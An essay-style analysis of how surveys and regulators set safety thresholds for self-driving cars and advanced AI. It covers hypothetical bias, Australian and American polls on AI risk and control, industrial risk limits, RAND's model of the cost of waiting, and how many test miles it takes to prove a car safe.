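People who are already suspicious may react differently. On June 27, 2026, a Waymo turning off the Old Kent Road in London collided with an oncoming motorbike, and a photograph spread online. O'Malley (2026), in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, reports that many people took it as conclusive proof that the cars were dangerous. But comments under a photograph come from people who felt strongly enough to write, and the Greater London Authority's poll had closed eight days before the collision, so it could not measure the wider public's reaction.

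So far, individual crashes seem to have affected robotaxis mainly through how companies and regulators responded. Uber and Cruise stopped operating theirs, so we can't observe how many of their passengers would have come back.

### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Researchers usually measure it by asking one group what it would pay for something, asking another group to actually pay, and dividing the first average by the second.

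In a 2001 meta-analysis of 29 studies, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about 3 on average. James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies in 2005 and found a median factor of only 1.35, though a few studies with very large gaps raised the mean to 2.6. At the median factor, someone who says they would pay $13.50 would actually pay $10.

Transport researchers have also found a gap in the other direction. David Brownstone and Kenneth Small reported in 2005 that drivers' use of toll lanes in Southern California implied that they valued an hour saved at $20 to $40, while their answers to hypothetical questions implied less than half that. Perhaps people are less patient when they are late for work than when they are filling in a questionnaire.

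The bias could inflate answers about robotaxis in two ways, with opposite effects. People may overstate their willingness to try something new, which would make polls exaggerate future ridership. They may also overstate how much safety they need, since they give up nothing by asking for more in a survey, and then ride in cars less safe than they said they required.

Some evidence of the first kind comes from the May 2026 YouGov poll, in which 32% of Americans hadn't been in a driverless car but definitely or probably wanted to ride in one. Among the 19% who believed that driverless taxis ran in their city or town, only about one in six had taken one. Some of those services were new, and some respondents may have been wrong about having one nearby, so the gap will probably shrink. Still, wanting to ride in a driverless car clearly doesn't lead people to do it very quickly.

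There is less evidence of the second kind. Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* found Britons more willing to try a driverless taxi than comfortable with the idea, and 60% of the American riders in the Pew survey were less than very comfortable with a kind of ride they had already taken. Swedish physicians use AI chat tools that they trust only moderately. People evidently don't wait for complete confidence before using a machine. But nobody seems to have asked people for a safety threshold and then recorded whether they took a robotaxi that fell below it.

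Based on this evidence, I think people will ride at lower levels of safety than they say they require, but we can't estimate how much lower from the meta-analyses. Those studies compare the amounts people say they would pay with the amounts they actually pay, while a safety threshold is a demand for fewer crashes.

### What riding doesn't reveal

A passenger's choice to ride shows how much risk they accept only if they know the risk. Few Americans do, given how many believe that driverless cars are more dangerous than the average driver. Some riders may have overestimated the danger and gone anyway, which would make them more tolerant of risk than the crash record suggests. Others may never have thought about the risk because they assumed that a city wouldn't allow an unsafe taxi.

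Many people see advantages in robotaxis that have nothing to do with crashes. When YouGov asked Americans in May 2026 what was better about a driverless taxi than one with a driver, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% chose availability at all hours and 34% chose not having to talk to anyone. Only 17% chose fewer accidents. A woman who takes a robotaxi home at 2 a.m. may be avoiding a driver she doesn't know, and her choice would reflect her fear of that driver as much as her tolerance for software errors.

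Ridership also leaves out people outside the car. In the same poll, 62% of Americans said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. Pedestrians can avoid robotaxis only by staying off the streets, so the fact that they still walk there isn't evidence that they accept the risk.

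## What do surveys say about advanced AI and AI agents?

Large majorities want advanced AI to be extremely safe and say they would wait years for it, but their answers rarely give a safety threshold. Most polls ask whether people support a rule, such as an off switch or a government review. One Australian survey comes closer to a threshold because it compared AI with a real industry and asked about specific chances of catastrophe. Its most quoted result, that AI is 4,000 times riskier than people expect it to be, depends heavily on how it is calculated.

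### As safe as flying

The University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians for its Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025. Noetel (2026), a psychologist at the university, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of them expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half wouldn't accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

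The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 26, 2025. ChatGPT had been public for three years by then, so many respondents had probably used a chatbot, but none had experienced the catastrophes in the questions.

The university's published summaries give the results but not the wording of the questions. This matters most for the 94%, because "as safe as aviation" has no obvious meaning for AI. In the driving surveys, people compared two ways of doing the same thing, but chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a flight, so someone has to choose which unit of use to compare. If people had a billion chatbot conversations a day and one in 30 million led to a death, the rate per use would match aviation's, yet about 12,000 people would die each year, some 80 times as many as in airline crashes. Respondents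 may also have meant only that governments should regulate AI as seriously as they regulate airlines.

### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. These figures are consistent with about 4.5 billion passenger flights a year, which is close to the real number. For AI, Noetel cites forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, or 30,000 times according to AI experts, but doesn't show the calculation.

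The multiple of 4,000 implies a yearly risk of one in 7,500 (4,000 times one in 30 million). A 1% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100 would give that yearly risk. But the lowest forecast in the article is 2%, which would make the multiple 8,000.

The article also says the risk is like five Dreamliners crashing every day, which suggests a different method. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, enough to fill five planes with about 330 people each. A 2% chance of catastrophe would produce that average only if the catastrophe killed about 28% of the world's population.

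The table shows how much the multiple varies with the method. Its figures are based on a population of eight billion and a risk spread evenly over 75 years.

| What is compared | 2% forecast | 12% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| chance of catastrophe by 2100 ÷ risk of one flight | 600,000 | 3.6 million |
| yearly chance of catastrophe ÷ risk of one flight | 8,000 | 48,000 |
| average yearly deaths if a catastrophe kills everyone ÷ yearly deaths in aviation | 14,000 | 85,000 |
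| average yearly deaths if a catastrophe kills one person in ten ÷ yearly deaths in aviation | 1,400 | 8,500 |
| chance of dying by 2100 if a catastrophe kills everyone ÷ risk of 300 flights | 2,000 | 12,000 |

The first two rows compare the risk of a worldwide disaster with one passenger's risk on one trip, so their units don't match. The two rows about yearly deaths use matching units, but their results differ tenfold depending on the definition of "catastrophe". The last row assumes someone takes four flights a year for 75 years. For a business traveler who takes 40 flights a year, the lower forecast gives a multiple of only 200.

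Noetel's broader conclusion holds under all of these calculations. If the forecasts are even roughly right, AI is far riskier than flying. The chance of human extinction by 2100 would have to be about one in 700,000 for the expected yearly deaths to match aviation's.

The forecasts are the weaker part of the argument. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, because a forecaster's record comes from questions that have already been settled. Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe also range from effectively zero to 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). At the lowest estimates, there is no gap between AI and aviation.

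Experts don't always mean the same thing by "catastrophic" either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that Noetel also helped lead, questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 about harms over the next five years. The experts thought that all 24 risks listed had more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. For five of the risks, including inequality and unemployment, they put the chance above 10% even if people took pragmatic steps to reduce them, according to the study's full report. A 5% chance within five years is already more than double the lowest forecast for the rest of the century. The most likely explanation is that experts who call mass unemployment catastrophic aren't predicting that it will kill a tenth of humanity.

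The Dreamliner comparison is misleading about timing too. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the forecasts cover decades of future AI systems. Five crashes a day would kill people every day, whereas a 2% forecast means a 98% chance that the catastrophe never happens this century. But average deaths may understate how bad extinction would be, because no one would be left to recover and no later generations would be born.

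Aviation is also an unusually strict standard. About one American in 9,300 dies on the roads each year. If a catastrophe that killed everyone had a 2% chance of happening by 2100, each person's average yearly risk would be one in 3,750, about 2.5 times the risk on American roads. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten, the yearly risk would be a quarter of the road risk. Most people accept the risk of driving, so a survey that used cars for comparison could have produced a much smaller gap from the same forecasts.

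### Waiting ten years or fifty

A 50-year delay is five times as long as a ten-year delay, yet majorities support both. This could be a sign of scope insensitivity, with people approving of "a delay" and paying little attention to its length. How strongly the result suggests this depends partly on the size of the majority for 50 years. Support of 75% would mean that almost everyone who supported ten years also supported 50, while support of 51% would mean that more than a third of them did not.

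Supporting both delays can also be consistent. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would save 360 million lives on average if the catastrophe would kill everyone, or 36 million if it would kill one person in ten. Suppose someone expects each year of delay to cause a million deaths by slowing medical progress, so that a 10-year delay would cause 10 million deaths and a 50-year delay would cause 50 million. This person should support both delays if a catastrophe means extinction, but only the shorter one if it means the death of one person in ten.

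Many Australians may not see a delay as a drawback. In an October 2025 survey of 1,413 adults by the polling company Roy Morgan, 65% said that AI creates more problems than it solves. Someone who believes this might welcome a 50-year delay even if it did nothing for safety. In that case, their support would not show how much risk they accept.

A follow-up survey could separate these explanations by randomly assigning groups different delays and reductions in risk. It should ask one group about a ten-year delay that leaves the risk at 5%. If 60% of that group supported the delay, only 20 of the original 80 percentage points of support would be a response to the safer outcome.

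The answers to the question about a 1% risk are harder to explain as a calculation. Suppose someone with 40 years left to live is offered 20 more, along with a 1% chance that everyone dies immediately. Accepting would give them 59.4 years on average instead of 40. A person who cared only about living longer should accept a risk of up to one in three. The half who refused 1% may have been thinking of their children, or may have felt that nobody has the right to risk everyone else's life. Some may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits.

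The other half didn't rule out the 1% risk, although it is about 7,000 times higher than an extinction risk equal to aviation's. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 44% expected AI to be as safe as flying and still didn't rule out the 1% risk. People seem to relax the standard considerably when offered something in return, as the Danes did when they had to choose between medical AI systems. The 94% is therefore a poor guide to what Australians would accept in exchange for large benefits.

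### The case for listening to the answers

Noetel argues that Australians' lack of trust holds back the adoption of AI, and that regulation would help fix this. Noetel was addressing the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government and had called AI-specific regulation a "last resort". Only 23% of survey respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

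These answers all point the same way, so a fault in any one question is unlikely to explain them. The measures Noetel recommends also don't depend on the figure of 4,000. A government can require companies to report incidents or protect whistleblowers without first deciding how many times safer AI must become.

The link to adoption is less certain. When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% of respondents chose privacy and 32% chose distrust of the companies that make it, so better privacy rules might increase adoption more than rules about catastrophes. Respondents also said that audits would increase their trust, but they gave up nothing by saying so, and we don't know whether they would use AI more once the audits existed.

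One SARA question probably made the demand for regulation look stronger than it is. When made to choose, 74% of respondents worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Those shares add up to 100%, so nobody could answer that they expected the government to get it about right. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) shows how much a middle option can matter. "Balanced" regulation was the most popular choice, but when the survey removed that option, 69% chose strict rules. That survey covered 2,010 adults in January 2026, according to *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026).

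### American polls about control

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters taken on June 10 and 11, 2026. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the institute weighted their answers to match the electorate. The institute describes its work as independent and says it wants to inform policymakers, the media and the public. Its report reads as a case for binding regulation.

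These voters had more reason than earlier respondents to think about dangerous AI. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic had released Claude Mythos only to vetted organizations working on defense. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

In the poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. These questions offered no competing option, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. But that tendency can't fully explain the high agreement, because three other proposals without a competing option got only 59% to 71% agreement.

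Neither result gives a regulator a level of safety to enforce. The institute acknowledges that its question didn't specify how an off switch would work. An off switch could mean cutting the power to a data center or withdrawing customers' access to a model, and an engineer would want to know how often it was allowed to fail. "Guaranteed" implies that it would never fail, which no test can establish. "Demonstrate control" is loose enough that a company could claim to have done it after a handful of successful trials.

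The institute also made voters choose between two policies at a time, in most cases presenting each with the strongest objection to it. The table shows the results for the most advanced AI.

| Choice offered | Mandatory standards | Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| standards or no regulation | 78% | not offered | 8% |
| standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | not offered |
| a ban or no regulation | not offered | 63% | 17% |

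A campaigner could report that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent that only 21% do. The institute interprets the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. Support for banning data centers locally also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included safety requirements.

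The results form a consistent ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. This is some evidence that voters weren't making up their answers on the spot. But we can't infer how strict the standards should be from a preference for standards over a ban.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, has the same limitation. It found that most respondents opposed developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on AI risk and organized a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Three quarters of respondents wanted strong regulation, with oversight like that of medicines. A regulator might approve a cancer drug that kills some patients because it saves more, but would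 never let an airline operate on those terms. Americans who want AI regulated like a drug may therefore want a quite different level of safety from Australians who want it to be as safe as a plane.

### How wording changes concern

People seem much less worried about AI when survey questions don't mention it. The research organization Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in the UK to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Roy Morgan's poll asked Australians directly about AI, and 25% said it poses a risk of extinction within the next 20 years. Some of the difference may be because the surveys covered different countries and dates, but it is also much easier to agree that something is a risk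 than to name it unprompted among the top three.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap. About 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but in a June 2025 survey of roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers say they want to mobilize public support for regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. But a message can fail to mobilize people who believe it, because they may think extinction is a serious danger that they can do nothing about.

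Neuroscience News describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 people saw different accounts of AI's dangers. Reading about future catastrophes made people more concerned about them. People still worried more about present harms such as bias and disinformation, and the warnings didn't reduce that worry.

None of this research shows whether a frightening message changes the level of safety people require. As with robotaxis, people may turn against AI because they think it is more dangerous, even if the highest risk they would accept hasn't fallen. Researchers could test this by showing people different messages, then asking them to estimate the risk and give the highest risk they would accept.

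### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email or buying goods, with little supervision. To set a threshold for one, we need to know how often people would accept it making a mistake, and which actions they would want to approve beforehand. The polls on advanced AI measure neither. SARA's figures concern catastrophes for the whole of society, and the American questions about control concern the most powerful systems, so we can learn little from them about smaller mistakes, such as an assistant ordering the wrong groceries.

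The consultancy EY (2026) came closer to the subject when it asked Australians and New Zealanders whether they would use "autonomous AI", an "AI assistant" or neither. EY found that people were weighing the trade-offs more carefully as AI moved from helping with decisions to acting more autonomously, and that loss of control was among their main concerns. But we can't infer an acceptable error rate from a preference for an assistant over an autonomous system. Someone might choose the assistant because they expect an autonomous system to make mistakes, or because they enjoy doing the task themselves.

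In September 2025, 64 experts assessed five threats from AI, including "unreliable agent actions", according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*. Their answers can help a government decide which threats to worry about, but they don't show how reliable the public wants an agent to be.

Few academic studies of public attitudes had covered the most advanced AI systems by early 2025. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and reports on public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence was "almost absent from the empirical studies". The largest group, 99 of the 251, covered AI in general. Others covered robots, self-driving cars, generative AI and automated decisions, but AI agents weren't a separate category. The review finished collecting studies in March 2025, so it doesn't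 cover later research.

Survey designers asking about agents would have to define what counts as one mistake. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will complete only about 82% of its tasks without an error. A respondent who accepts "99% accuracy" may be imagining errors in one task in 100, when the agent would make errors in almost one in five.

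Researchers would also have to specify whether the agent asks for approval. They could describe an agent that books travel and tell different groups that it makes a wrong booking once in 20, 100 or 500 trips. Half of each group would read that the agent asks before paying, and everyone would see how often a human assistant makes the same mistake. If people accepted one error in 20 with approval but only one in 100 without it, they would be treating the approval step as equivalent to a fivefold reduction in errors. The researchers should also vary whether the booking is refundable, because people may tolerate many more mistakes if they can undo them.

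The survey should mention that an agent that asks before every purchase will interrupt its user 30 times a month if it makes 30 purchases. People who say they want to approve everything may soon start clicking "yes" without reading, much as many people in the chatbot experiments accepted wrong answers. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to let some respondents use the agent for a few weeks, add a few wrong purchases without telling them, and count how many they catch.

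## How are safety bars set in practice, and what would a stricter one cost?

Officials and experts usually chose the main safety bars for cars, nuclear plants and advanced AI and invited comments, though companies mostly choose the bars for the most capable AI models. None of these bars came from a survey. According to the best-known estimate, a much stricter bar for self-driving cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths, but this assumes that releasing the cars early makes them improve and spread sooner. It can be very hard to prove that a car has met even a modest bar.

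### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles. Its aims are that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads should be safer with them than without them. The government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government took comments until September 9, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

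The Act would permit a standard higher than "careful and competent", but the draft sets the minimum at "equivalent". Its ten principles describe behavior, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and none contains a number. One defines the human baseline more precisely, as British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. By the American figures used earlier for drunk and distracted driving, a car that only just matched such a driver would have at most 1.6 times fewer fatal crashes than the average driver, far below "four to five times".

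Public opinion influenced this bar but did not decide it. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had asked whether self-driving vehicles should match a competent and careful driver, match a driver who never causes an accident, or be safer than average overall. Everyone who replied wanted them to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, so the commissions recommended leaving the standard to the transport secretary. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against.

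The government also knew of survey research by DG Cities suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. It kept the lower one because nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, because a draft United Nations regulation uses the same "competent and careful" wording, and because extra requirements would probably delay the cars and their safety benefits.

The workshops the government commissioned support its choice less than they seem to. The Department for Transport reports that the 84 participants grew more confident in the benchmark after seeing a graph that presented it as a "golden standard" above the average driver. In their recommendations, the researchers equate the benchmark with the very best drivers, but the consultation paper describes it only as higher than average. Some participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter bar than the one in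 the draft.

A workshop participant and a respondent to an earlier call for evidence suggested a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined to set one. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, collision records vary in quality between police forces, and the results would arrive only after the government had authorized the vehicle.

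### Limits written as numbers

Germany's bar is lower still. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry concluded that licensing automated driving was justifiable only if it promised to cause less harm than human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. The commission's 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop. Any safety ratio above 1 would satisfy that rule. As Shariff and colleagues point out, how much safer the cars should be remained an open question.

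Regulators of industrial hazards have been more willing to set numerical limits. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public on whom it is imposed, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must adopt every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For workers, the upper limit is one in 1,000.

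The HSE doesn't apply these bands to ordinary traffic, but they put the survey multiples in perspective. The American road risk of about one in 9,300 a year would fall just outside the tolerable band. Cars five times as safe would bring it to about one in 46,000, inside the band, but their makers would still have to keep improving them. Reaching the broadly acceptable level would mean cutting the current risk more than a hundredfold. A system like this doesn't need a single threshold for sufficient safety, because the duty to reduce risk continues well below the level at which operation becomes legal.

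The HSE developed the framework after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. It issued a version for public comment in 1988 and revised it in 1992. Officials proposed the numbers, partly by looking at risks that people already ran.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held workshops and took comments before adopting its safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. The accidental death risk is about one in 2,000 a year, so the first goal limits the added risk to about one in two million a year. The commission uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, but a plant doesn't have to pass them as a test to get a license.

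Nuclear power was the most dreaded technology in the surveys of 1978 and 2013, and it has one of the strictest numerical goals. Dread may explain the strict goal, but so may the scale of a reactor accident, which can harm a whole region at once and is a reason for strictness even if nobody is unusually afraid.

### Who chooses the number for advanced AI?

Current rules mostly require companies that develop the most capable AI models to choose thresholds and explain them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define their own tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to justify accepting the remaining risk. The code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

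California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines how severe a catastrophe has to be, for example more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, but sets no limit on how likely one may be.

The number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), while official frameworks focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. The report also describes three leading developers that added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. That possibility triggered the safeguards without any estimate of how many people might die.

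*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate and can't replace one. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and a new model raises that chance to one in 1,000. The yearly chance of an attack would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. A laboratory test might help estimate the tenfold increase, but not how many groups will try or how many people an attack would kill.

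Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers model such scenarios, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would resemble nuclear regulation, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures leading up to it. But they deliberately leave the limit to policymakers, and say that choosing it calls for democratic deliberation.

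Leaving thresholds to companies was also the option that participants in the British workshops on self-driving vehicles liked least. They thought government should set the safety benchmark, were hesitant about developers setting their own standards, and distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers. The workshops did not cover AI models, but it is hard to see why participants would trust AI developers more.

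### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organization, estimated how many people would die if regulators allowed sales of self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and how many would die if regulators waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares yearly road deaths in a future with self-driving cars and one without them. The user supplies the assumptions, including how much people drive, how quickly ordinary cars become safer, how fast self-driving cars spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade older self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves stress that the model works out what would follow from these assumptions and doesn't predict whether they will hold.

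The two researchers ran 500 scenarios. The table shows the pair featured in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| first sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| safety at first sale, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | about 90% safer |
| year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| year they account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
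| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths than early release. According to the report's abstract, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term in any scenario, and the long-term totals ranged from comparable to more than half a million higher. In the short term, early release led to fewer deaths in most scenarios but not all.

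The first cars, which are barely safer than human drivers, save few of those lives. Human drivers were involved in about 37,000 US road deaths in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer and covered 1% of the miles would have prevented about 37 of those deaths, while cars that were 90% safer and covered 80% of the miles would have prevented more than 26,000. In the model, a delay leads to many more deaths mainly because it postpones the years when safe cars are widespread.

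The result therefore depends on whether early sales bring those years forward. Kalra and Groves reasoned that the cars improve as they drive more miles, so a larger fleet improves faster. Since then, companies have improved their cars without selling the public one that was only 10% safer. Waymo used taxi fleets in a few cities, and its 81% reduction in injury crashes already exceeds the 75% bar. This suggests that a strict bar for mass sales would lead to fewer extra deaths than RAND's scenarios imply, provided that regulators still allow small fleets. If regulators had applied the same bar to Waymo's first driverless rides, the company could hardly have collected the evidence it now has.

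Whether people would use the early cars is another major uncertainty, as Shariff and colleagues point out. Only 11% of their respondents would accept them. But 11% of the population is enough for the first few years, and most buyers already hold back in RAND's early scenario, where the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles driven. The cars would be about 90% safer by the time the hesitant majority had to decide.

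(RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It says neither he nor those companies influenced the report.)

### Would early crashes set the technology back?

Kalra herself raised the main objection to releasing cars as soon as they are slightly safer than people. A backlash against a crash, even by a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt", which might then cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right bar was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect.

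We can use RAND's two scenarios to calculate how likely a backlash would have to be for late release of self-driving cars to save more lives on average than early release. If a backlash meant the cars saved nobody by 2070, and late release carried no risk of one, the chance of a backlash after early release would have to exceed 47%. If the backlash only slowed adoption, so that the cars still saved 300,000 lives, the chance would have to exceed 65%.

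Those are high probabilities, but an early bar would also give people many more crashes to react to. If self-driving cars covered a tenth of American miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would be involved in about 3,300 deaths a year, or nine a day. If they were 90% safer, there would be about one a day. The less safe cars would still save roughly 370 lives a year, but nobody could identify the people saved.

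The crashes that ended the Uber and Cruise programs didn't stop the rest of the industry, which counts against the most extreme version of the objection. But both companies ran small fleets, and no country has yet had nine robotaxi deaths a day. Surveys of safety thresholds don't help much here, because they measure what people say they would ride in, not how they would react to a run of fatal crashes.

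It also matters who bears the risk while the cars improve. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, notes that rapid adoption raises ethical questions about transferring risk between future and current users. A car 10% safer than average is an improvement for the average driver, but on the figures used earlier it could have almost one and a half times as many fatal crashes as a sober, attentive driver.

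### How many miles prove a car is safe?

A regulator who picks a bar must still find out whether a car meets it, and deaths are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, we need enough death-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%. This happens when *rn* is about 3, so we need about 3/*r* miles.

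The US road-safety agency puts the American rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 (NHTSA, 2026). Showing that a car matches this rate takes about 250 million miles without a death, and showing that it is at least five times as safe takes about 1.26 billion. Any death during the test raises the number of miles required, as the table shows.

| What the record must show, with 95% confidence | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
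|---|---|---|---|
| at least as safe as human drivers | 252 million miles | 399 million | 529 million |
| at least twice as safe | 503 million | 797 million | 1.06 billion |
| at least five times as safe | 1.26 billion | 1.99 billion | 2.65 billion |
| at least ten times as safe | 2.52 billion | 3.99 billion | 5.29 billion |

These are minimums, and the test is designed so that a car that only just meets the bar has a 5% chance of finishing without a death. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car must be about 13 times as safe as the bar requires. If the bar is five times as safe as human drivers, the car must be 67 times as safe as they are. A longer test that tolerates some deaths is less likely to fail a car that is safer than the bar requires, but a car ten times as safe as human drivers would still need about 8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is at least five times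 as safe.

RAND's early bar runs into the same problem. Proof takes longer the closer a car's true safety is to the bar. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any advantage in deaths, and a car 5% safer would need 215 billion. Their formula gives about 51 billion miles for a car 10% safer, the level at which Kalra and Groves would release it, so nobody could confirm from death records that a car had reached that level.

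Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The cars would take 12.5 years to complete their version of the basic test and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. In the mailing-list exchange, the software researcher Derek Jones objected that 100 cars is far too few, since a fleet of 100,000 driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini answered that this confuses two questions, because a large fleet can show that it has been safe after regulators have let it operate, but they have to decide whether to allow it beforehand.

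Stricter targets soon require more test driving than even a large fleet could manage. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) considers a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, with one fatal error in a billion hours of driving. At about 30 miles per hour, demonstrating that takes 30 billion miles. Developers could drive most of those miles in a simulator, but then someone has to show that the simulator is realistic enough.

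Engineers test and analyze a car before it carries anyone, so they already have some evidence about its safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayesian statistics to combine earlier confidence in a system with its driving record. The number of miles needed to demonstrate safety was still "prohibitively high", both in an example with 43 deaths and in one with a single death.

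All these calculations also assume that neither the car nor the roads change during the test. A major software update can make old miles less relevant. The human baseline also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA estimates that it fell from 1.19 to 1.10 between 2024 and 2025, which alone raises the fivefold requirement from 1.26 to 1.36 billion miles. In Britain, where the death rate per mile is less than half the American rate, the same proof would take more than twice as many miles.

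Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing a car's injury rate takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches it. A car that is 20% safer would need 161 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. They recommend pilot programs and rules that regulators revise at scheduled reviews as evidence accumulates.

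A pilot program can limit the harm from approving an unsafe fleet. Over 10 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would cause about 8 reported injuries, and a fleet three times as dangerous would cause about 23. The regulator could stop the dangerous fleet then, when it would be expected to have caused only 0.36 deaths. This works if deaths rise roughly in line with injuries. A pilot would give little warning of a fault that stays hidden in ordinary driving and then affects thousands of cars at once, such as a cyberattack or a bad software update.

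## Should survey answers set deployment bars for AI agents?

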